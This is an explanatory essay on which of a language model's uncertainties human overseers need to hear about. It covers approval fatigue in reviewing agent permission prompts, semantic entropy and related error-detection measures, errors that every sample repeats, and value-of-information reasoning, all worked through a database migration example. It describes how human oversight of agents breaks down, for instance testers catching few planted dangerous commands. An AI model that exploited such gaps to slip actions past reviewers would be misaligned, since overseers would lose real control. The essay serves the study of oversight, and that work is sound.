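# Which of a model's uncertainties human overseers need to be told about

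## What does an overseer decide, and what can a model be unsure of?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers, so people who rely on one have to supervise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. An overseer is whoever reads a model's output and decides whether to accept, check, change or stop it. That decision is easier if the output marks what is doubtful, but an answer can be doubtful in a dozen respects at once, and most of those doubts may not affect what the overseer does next.

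### Who oversees, and what they can do

Most overseers would not call themselves that. In a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter use chatbots daily, and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Anyone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule and then decides whether to look the rule up is overseeing it informally. A physician does so more formally when reading a software-drafted reply to a patient before sending it. An engineer also does so when supervising an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files, and that sometimes pauses for permission. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the engineer's position is awkward, because the same person wants the job finished and has to keep it from going wrong.

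These people differ in what they can do about a bad output. The chatbot user can ignore the answer, ask again or look elsewhere. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. Agent platforms offer finer control than approving or rejecting an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode in which a person confirms a proposed action and another that returns control to the person, who can change the action's parameters or add context before it runs. The same document lists reviewing a plan before execution and redirecting an agent mid-task. Its list also includes having the agent report its uncertainty and flag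 irreversible actions.

### Why attention runs short

All of these powers depend on someone reading what the agent produces, but agents generate plans, commands, tool results and reasoning faster than a person can review them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a consequence that they and others call approval fatigue, in which users keep approving an agent's requests without paying close attention to them.

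That is a position paper, but measurements support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That number alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replace an ordinary permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers at work may well do better, since the testers had no codebase of their own to lose and Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic checker that replaces the prompts. Low stakes less easily explain the decline within a session, because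 the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that overseers don't simply approve everything, since users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, but people do seem to engage with questions they can judge. They often can't judge a request to run a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of the reports to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

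The same trouble has a longer record in medicine, where electronic health records have shown clinicians warnings and reminders for years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about 19% of them. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept each one. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline with time. This pattern suggests that clutter reduced acceptance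 more than overwork or boredom did. The data are observational, and clinicians often have good reason to override an alert. Still, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can reach 90% or more, and describes overriding as a habit that can carry over to true alerts.

Reviewers may not check documents carefully even when there are only a few. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe to use.

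Each sentence about uncertainty gives overseers more to read and weigh, which takes time and effort. If the clinicians' reminders are any guide, each useless sentence also makes overseers more likely to overlook the useful ones.

### How one answer conceals many

A model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The software then picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a set length. After the words "The change is", for instance, "reversible" might have a probability of 0.5 and "safe" 0.3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Each pick changes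 the probabilities for the next, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge early and make different claims. The probabilities of all the answers a model could produce to one prompt make up its output distribution, and a reader normally sees a single sample from it.

Entropy measures, in bits, how widely probability is spread over alternatives. Each alternative with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), so two equally likely answers give 1 bit and one certain answer gives 0. Confidence applies to a single answer or claim. If nine samples in ten contain a claim, a simple estimate of the model's confidence in it is 0.9. Neither measure shows whether the model is right. A model that learned a falsehood from its training data may repeat it in every sample, with zero entropy and full confidence. Calibration is how well confidence matches truth over many cases. Of the claims a calibrated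 model makes with 90% confidence, 90% are true.

The finished text shows few signs of any of this, and its polish seems to discourage people from checking. Anthropic studied almost 10,000 conversations with its Claude models and found that fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when the conversation produced something like a document or a small app, according to The Decoder's article on the company's AI Fluency Index. The difference is small, and people who ask for a document may differ in other ways from people who ask a question.

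### A migration that needs approval

Suppose an engineering team wants to change the structure of a live database (a migration). The migration affects tables used by a query that has been running slowly. A model reviews the migration and writes a report that explains the slow query, states whether the team can undo the migration, and recommends approval. An engineer then has to decide what to do. Although Anthropic is confident in automatic checks, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

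The engineer can approve the migration immediately or first run a check that takes one hour and prevents any other loss of time. Approving without the check loses 20 hours if the migration turns out to be irreversible, and no time if it is reversible.

Suppose the model writes the report ten times from the same prompt. All ten reports recommend approval, each in different wording. In six, the cause of the slow query is a missing index, which is a lookup structure that lets a database find a few rows without reading the whole table. In the other four, the cause is stale statistics, which means that the summary of its contents that the database uses to plan queries is out of date. According to nine of the reports, the team can roll the migration back, but according to the remaining one, it cannot.

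The variation in phrasing is lexical uncertainty. One report describes the migration as "reversible" and another contains "the team can revert this", but the engineer learns the same thing from both, so a report doesn't need to mention this uncertainty. The model's probabilities do cover all these phrasings, and a measure that counts every distinct string as a distinct answer will find ten answers here.

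Semantic uncertainty is uncertainty between answers that differ in meaning. The ten reports contain it in two places, the cause of the slow query and the possibility of rollback, and a single score for the whole report would not distinguish them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in medical answers, where a model can be highly confident of the general facts and unsure of one specific in the same reply. A coarse score is easy to read but hides where the uncertainty is, while a detailed display can overwhelm the reader.

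Only the doubt about rollback affects what the engineer does. Whether the culprit is an index or a set of statistics, the engineer has the same two options with the same consequences. But if one report in ten is a fair guide to the chance that the migration is irreversible, an hour's check is worth making to avoid the risk of losing 20 hours. Uncertainty is decision-relevant when disclosing it would or should change what the overseer does. The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to its importance. The reports divide six to four on the cause and nine to one on rollback, so the cause has the higher entropy, and a model that reported only its largest doubt would mention the index and omit the rollback.

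Relevance in this sense depends on the decision as well as the claim. A colleague whose job is to fix the slow query would care a lot about the six-to-four split, since building an index and refreshing statistics are different tasks. If the check took a week instead of an hour, the engineer might sensibly approve despite the doubt about rollback.

Researchers often sort uncertainty by its cause instead. Xia and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous or incomplete input and from the nature of language, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Either could explain the one dissenting report. The files may not show whether a backup exists, or the training data may have held little about this database system. Knowing the cause helps remove the doubt, because a missing file needs a different remedy from missing knowledge, but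 it doesn't settle whether the engineer needs to hear about the doubt.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the rule of thumb that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" (OpenAI, 2025). The words "or should" cover warnings that the user ought to act on but might not, as when a hurried engineer approves a change without making the check that the warning called for. OpenAI adds that the assistant should consider both how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the migration example, the model is more uncertain about the cause of the slow query, but a mistake about the rollback could do more harm.

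This leaves two questions. The first is which kind of uncertainty a model should report to its overseer. OpenAI's rule of thumb is one answer, but it isn't evidence that people decide better when models follow it. The second is whether a model can learn to report only the uncertainty that is relevant to the decision. Ten samples are enough to reveal the disagreement about rollback, but they don't show that the check takes an hour or that a mistake wastes 20 hours. Without some knowledge of the engineer's situation, a model can't pick out the one doubt worth mentioning.

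## How is uncertainty about meaning separated from uncertainty about wording?

The wording of the ten migration reports differs in every sentence, but they agree on most points of substance. To find where they disagree in substance, an engineer or a monitoring program first has to set aside the differences in wording. The model's own probabilities don't separate wording from meaning, because the model assigns them to tokens, which are pieces of wording.

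### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. For longer answers it is easier to add logarithms:

log₂ p(s | x) = Σᵢ log₂ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* the answer and *sᵢ* its *i*-th token. Sequence entropy applies the entropy formula to complete strings:

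H(S | x) = −Σₛ p(s | x) log₂ p(s | x)

The sum covers every string the model could write, and the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Nobody can compute the sum in full, so researchers sample some answers and average −log₂ p(s) over them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this estimate is unreliable, because improbable answers have such large values of −log₂ p(s) that they dominate the average.

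Longer answers also score as more uncertain merely because they are longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token report scores about 30 bits and a 400-token report about 61, although the model is equally sure of each token in both. The usual correction, length normalisation, divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, which gives both reports 0.15 bits per token. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. They note that the correction has little theoretical justification, and in their tests it had a large effect on one dataset and none on the other. Length normalisation also may not remove the bias. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that Vashurin and colleagues (2025) found that length still confounds scores that nominally correct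 for it.

Averaging can also hide an important word's uncertainty from an overseer. Suppose that "cannot" has a probability of 0.1 at the point where a 200-token report describes the rollback. Using the word adds 3.3 bits to the report's total, but that is less than 0.02 bits per token after normalisation, so the one word that matters to the engineer barely changes the average.

Neither version of the formula distinguishes a new claim from a new phrasing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three strings is 1.36 bits. Over the two meanings, with 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London, it is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.89 bits come from the choice between two ways of saying Paris. The same split holds in general:

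entropy over strings = entropy over meanings + average entropy of the phrasing within each meaning

Paraphrase can therefore only increase sequence entropy. Each additional way to say Paris raises the entropy of wording given meaning without changing the entropy over meanings. Interfaces that highlight improbable tokens have the same weakness, since a token may be improbable only because the model had several good synonyms.

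### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which estimates the entropy over meanings alone. To compute it, they sample several answers to the same prompt from one unmodified model, group the answers by meaning, add up the probabilities within each group, and take the entropy over the groups.

One statement entails another if its truth guarantees the truth of the other. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "The team can roll this back from last night's backup" entails "the team can roll this back", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these two would go into separate groups. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled pairs of sentences, classifies each ordered pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software puts the original question before both answers because a fragment like "Paris" makes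 no claim on its own. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. To check this step, the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

With *c* standing for a group of answers, the last two steps are:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers *s* in group *c*

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x), summed over the groups

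The first line needs the token probabilities, which some companies don't reveal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a discrete variant, in which a group's probability is its share of the sampled answers. If seven answers in ten fall into a group, its probability is 0.7. This variant needs only the text of the answers and approaches the full version as the number of samples grows. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as the full version.

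### The ten reports in bits

The discrete variant suits the migration example, since the engineer has ten reports and no probabilities. The result depends on how one groups them.

| Grouping | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 bits |
| By the cause of the slow query | 6 and 4 | 0.97 bits |
| By whether the team can roll back | 9 and 1 | 0.47 bits |

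We learn almost nothing about the model from the first figure, because ten distinct strings always give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a hundred would give 6.64. The second figure is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits. The third is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits, which is the smallest of the three and the only one that bears on approval.

Ten samples can miss a doubt this small. If the model would say that rollback is impossible in 10% of its reports, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten would say so, and the engineer would then see an entropy of zero.

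The table also depends on someone having already separated the two questions. Software that sorted whole reports would group them only if they agreed on everything. If the reports differed only on cause and rollback, it would find three groups and an entropy of about 1.3 bits, which wouldn't show which part was in doubt. Real reports differ in more details, so most would end up in groups of their own.

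Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they applied the method to short biographies written by GPT-4. Regenerating a sentence didn't help, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. So they had software split each biography into single factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. Across 150 claims about 21 people, this detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

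Another approach takes less computation because it reuses complete answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a classifier compares one claim with each of 25 fresh answers to the same prompt and records whether the answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's uncertainty score is the entropy over these three outcomes. This would give the engineer separate scores for the cause and the rollback. But a report that never mentions rollback counts as neither, so a model that often omits a topic can look uncertain about it without contradicting itself.

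### How well semantic entropy predicts mistakes

The standard test of an uncertainty measure is whether it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, quantifies this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random scores.

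Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from 2022, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a supplied passage. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than sequence entropy with or without length normalisation. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers also did fairly well, with 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

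In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test of six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder and sampled ten answers to each. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy. P(True), which shows the model its own answer and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score, averaged 0.698, even with worked examples in the prompt.

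Those results established the method on models that are now old, and its lead has since shrunk. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on twelve models that answer questions about images. Semantic entropy with ten samples and P(True) both averaged 0.71, but semantic entropy took eleven times as much compute as a plain answer and P(True) only twice as much. The best method depended on the length of the answer. On short answers, the highest entropy at any single token reached 0.75, slightly better than semantic entropy, because a model often repeats the same one-word answer even when it is uncertain, which leaves nothing to group. On long answers, the methods that compare meanings did best for small and medium models, but P(True) did better than they did in models of 26 billion parameters or more. Farquhar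 and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and suggested that it might catch up.

These figures also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks improbable tokens. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the token-entropy score on short answers fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when they computed it at a temperature of 0.1. An overseer therefore can't compare entropies in bits from two systems that use different sampling settings.

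### When two answers mean the same thing

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing, and the right decision depends on why someone is asking. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The software put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful, although few people who asked the question would have seen a conflict.

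*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by using degrees of similarity instead of groups. It scores each pair of answers in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The full date entails the year, but the year neither entails nor contradicts the full date, so that pair gets 1.5 out of 2, while "can roll back" and "cannot roll back" get 0. The method smooths these scores into a table of similarities, scales the table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy of the table's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity *k*, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The entropy is therefore 1 bit for unrelated answers (*k* = 0), 0.47 bits for *k* = 0.8, and 0 for identical answers (*k* = 1).

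Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their method, in which answers are either identical or unrelated in meaning. Across 60 pairings of models and datasets, their method usually did better than semantic entropy. With the largest Llama 2 model, it raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.77 to 0.84. With one Falcon model on search queries, the main version did slightly worse, at 0.76 against 0.78. In image tests by Seifi and colleagues, the method was the best on average, at 0.74.

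The entailment judge makes mistakes, and the order in which the software compares answers can change the groups. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, addresses both problems by using the judge to compare every pair of answers. The method treats each result as a noisy link, which is more likely between answers that share a meaning. A spectral clustering algorithm then finds the groups that best fit all the links at once. Liu proved that if the number of groups is known, the resulting entropy converges on the true value as the number of answers grows. In practice, the user has to estimate the number of groups.

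However, better statistics don't settle what should count as the same answer. "The team can roll this back" and "the team can roll this back if last night's backup finished" are close in meaning, so a graded measure would give a low entropy if the reports were divided between them, even though the engineer would want to know which one is true. Conversely, the two causes of the slow query differ in meaning, but the difference doesn't matter for the approval. Entailment captures what sentences imply about each other, and none of these measures includes how much harm a mistake would do. Decision theorists account for that harm with a more general quantity, Bayes risk, which is the expected loss from the best available choice.

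### Paying for fewer samples

Sampling takes nearly all of the extra compute, because the entailment model is small and has few answers to compare. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Sampling ten extra answers to a trivia question takes little compute, but ten runs of an agent that reads a codebase before it writes its report could take a lot.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid sampling at the time of use. They sampled ten answers to each of many training questions, labelled each question as high or low in semantic entropy, and trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. Training requires only the model's own samples and no correct answers. The probes predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending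 on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse using the hidden state from just before the model wrote its first word, so that state already contains some information about how the model's answers will diverge.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probes relied on some superficial feature of the questions by adding passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though it had not been trained on such passages. On unfamiliar types of question, the probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 8 to 10 points of AUROC for the smaller models, but they did worse than full sampling.

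*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) presents a newer method that needs neither multiple samples nor hidden states. It combines the average and highest token entropy from a single answer and compares the result with a reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it performed statistically indistinguishably from methods that draw many samples. An overseer may therefore no longer need semantic entropy to flag a short answer as unreliable. But the method gives one score for the whole answer, which wouldn't separate the rollback from the slow query.

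### Why agreement can track accuracy

Nothing so far guarantees that a claim found in nine reports out of ten is true 90% of the time. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. This training rewards accurate probabilities for tokens, but it is not obvious that it also makes probabilities for meanings accurate.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why a language model's confidence in its answers often matches its accuracy. They sample many responses to a question, reduce each one to a short standard answer, and define the model's semantic confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its share is 70%.

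Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its training loss would fall if it shifted some probability away from every phrasing of its most likely answer. With two possible answers, moving from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss from 1.00 to 0.97 bits per question. Training works by reducing this loss, so a miscalibrated model is one that training has left with an easy improvement to make. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. The claim that training finds these improvements is an assumption with partial theoretical support.

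The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide between different meanings. Because it writes one token at a time, it can't otherwise lower the probability of every "Paris" answer. Such a prediction is plausible for a trivia question but much less so for a problem that the model solves by writing out many steps of reasoning, since the answer isn't settled until the steps are done. The argument also covers only training that penalises inaccurate probabilities, and many developers go on to train their models with reinforcement learning or on human preferences, which reward good answers instead.

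Nakkiran and colleagues found support for this in more than 650 experiments. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and the small ones were no worse than the large ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family with three published versions, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences. Written-out reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics, sometimes making models underconfident. On school arithmetic, for example, a base model's most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

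An assistant that reviews database migrations has probably had the further training and may well reason at length before it writes, so it is one of the systems for which this theory predicts no calibration. If one report in ten dissents, that is good evidence that the model's answers are unstable. But the engineer can treat it as a 10% chance that the migration is irreversible only if someone has compared such proportions of dissenting reports with the outcomes of past migrations.

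### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a misconception learned from training data. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this from the start and aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model names the target of a cancer drug correctly in some samples and gives a neighbouring mutation in others.

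Semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and separated the errors that the model repeated in every sample from those that varied. With one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. It can fall below chance (0.5) because correct answers sometimes vary a little, whereas repeated errors by definition never do. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy reached only 0.58 and probes that classify hidden states as correct or incorrect reached 0.77 to 0.92.

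Semantic energy is an attempt to measure uncertainty even when all the samples agree. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which discards their overall size. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that this size carries information, because logits tend to be larger on material like the training data. They group the answers as before but score each group by its average logit, and treat a low average as a sign of doubt. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while semantic energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67. At that level, many repeated errors are still hard to distinguish from correct answers.

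A second model may help more to detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model repeated an error. Combining a probe on the original model's hidden states with a probe on another model's hidden states improved detection of repeated errors in every case. For the Llama model on science questions, the detection score rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

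Errors that a model repeats across samples seem likely to make up a growing share of its mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer as models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi tested two Qwen models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the weights were the same in both conditions. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their samples right fell by a factor of 2.7. An overseer of a reasoning model therefore has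 fewer mistakes to catch, but disagreement between samples reveals a smaller share of the remaining ones.

If the model had misread the same configuration file on every run, it would have claimed in all ten reports that the team could roll back the migration, and the entropy of that claim would be zero. The hour-long check could still reveal the error, because its result depends on the database rather than on how often the model repeats the claim.

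## When does an uncertainty matter to a decision?

A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits whether the reports disagree about rollback or about the name of a column. To tell these doubts apart, the engineer has to consider what each action would cost in each case. In hours lost, the choice looks like this:

| | If the migration is reversible | If it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | 20 |
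| Check first | 1 | 1 |

Decision theorists call such a table a loss function. Together with the probabilities, it determines which action is best, and therefore which uncertainties could change the choice.

### How likely a fault has to be

If *p* is the chance that the migration is irreversible, approving it immediately loses 20*p* hours on average, and checking first loses 1 hour. These losses are equal when *p* is 5%. This is the engineer's action threshold, the probability of a fault at which the best action changes.

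Suppose the engineer estimates from experience that the risk is 1%, and the model's report says only that the migration is reversible. The engineer approves it, expecting to lose 0.2 hours on average. If the report instead includes a sentence about rollback that puts the risk at 10%, the engineer checks first. By that better-informed estimate, approving without checking would lose 2 hours on average, so the sentence cuts the expected loss from 2 hours to 1.

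A check is worth doing if the probability of a mistake is at least the time the check takes divided by the time the mistake would waste. If a one-hour check would prevent a mistake that wastes 200 hours, a 0.5% risk is enough to justify it. If the check took 40 hours and the mistake would waste only 20, the required probability would be 2, which is impossible.

The engineer doesn't need a precise probability, because checking is the right choice whether the true risk is 6% or 30%. One dissenting report in ten is therefore enough to act on, even though it isn't a calibrated estimate of 10%. Mistakes near the threshold also waste little time. Checking when the risk is really 4% wastes 0.2 hours on average.

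A vague phrase is precise enough for a decision if every probability it might mean leads to the same choice. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay by the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, retells a story from the US intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. A 1951 estimate had described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%. That whole range is above the engineer's 5% threshold, so hearing that there was "a serious possibility" that the migration is irreversible would be enough for the engineer to decide. A government that would mobilise at 50% couldn't decide from the same phrase, because the range extends to both sides of its threshold.

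Fischhoff's essay also shows how a warning without a number can mislead. In October 2005, he asked public health experts how likely H5N1 bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most put the chance at around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects they had noticed the health experts' alarm and inferred a high probability from it. But with an expected fatality rate of 15%, even a 10% chance was alarming. People who overestimate the probability may still prepare correctly, but they are more likely to dismiss the experts as alarmist if no pandemic follows.

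### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of information, the source of the entropy formula, uses only probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either gives the same number of bits.

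Write L(a, θ) for the loss from action *a* when the true state of affairs is θ. The value of perfect information, which means learning θ for certain before acting, is:

VPI = minₐ Σ p(θ) L(a, θ) − Σ p(θ) minₐ L(a, θ)

Both sums run over the possible values of θ, but the engineer picks a single action for all of them in the first term and the best action for each in the second. At a risk of 10%, the first term is 1 hour, the loss from checking. The second is 0.1 hours, because an engineer who knew the answer would approve immediately in the 90% of cases where the migration is reversible and spend the hour only in the others. An instant and reliable answer about rollback would therefore be worth up to the difference, 0.9 hours or 54 minutes of the engineer's time.

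Usually an overseer can learn about only one of several unknowns. If *X* is the one that the overseer could learn about and *Y* stands for the rest, the value of learning *X* is:

V(X) = minₐ E[L(a, X, Y)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a, X, Y) | X] ]

E stands for the average over the probabilities, and the bar means "given". The overseer learns *X*, chooses the action that is best on average over what is still unknown, and compares the result with that of choosing without knowing *X*.

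Howard illustrated this with a company bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, which earns 27/96 on average. Learning its own costs before bidding would add only 1/96, but learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid has twice the range, which makes it only one bit more uncertain by Shannon's measure, but learning it is worth 27 times as much. Learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 from adding the two separate values, so an overseer can't always value uncertainties separately and add up the results.

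### Reporting a doubt and resolving it

When a model reports a 10% risk, the engineer still has to decide without knowing whether the migration is reversible. Resolving the uncertainty would mean finding that out. Reporting the uncertainty and resolving it have different values, which the table gives in hours for an engineer who would approve the migration if the report didn't mention the risk.

| Chance that the migration is irreversible | Best action | Value of reporting the chance | Further value of a free, certain answer |
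|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approve | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4% | Approve | 0 | 0.76 |
| 10% | Check | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Check | 9 | 0.50 |
| 90% | Check | 17 | 0.10 |

Reporting an uncertainty becomes more valuable as the risk rises, because approval becomes a worse mistake. Resolving it is worth most at the threshold, where neither action is clearly better and the answer is worth 0.95 hours. It is worth little at 90% risk, because the engineer will check anyway and the answer would probably confirm that choice. A model that ranked its uncertainties by the value of resolving them could therefore rank this one near the bottom when the engineer most needs to hear about it.

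The third column also depends on what the engineer would have done without the warning. If the team already checks every migration, reporting the risk has no value, however likely the risk is. A model's estimate of a warning's value therefore has to account for what the reader already assumes, which human experts often misjudge. Fischhoff says experts sometimes don't mention uncertainty because they believe it is obvious and not worth the listener's time, and that people in general overestimate how much of what they know goes without saying.

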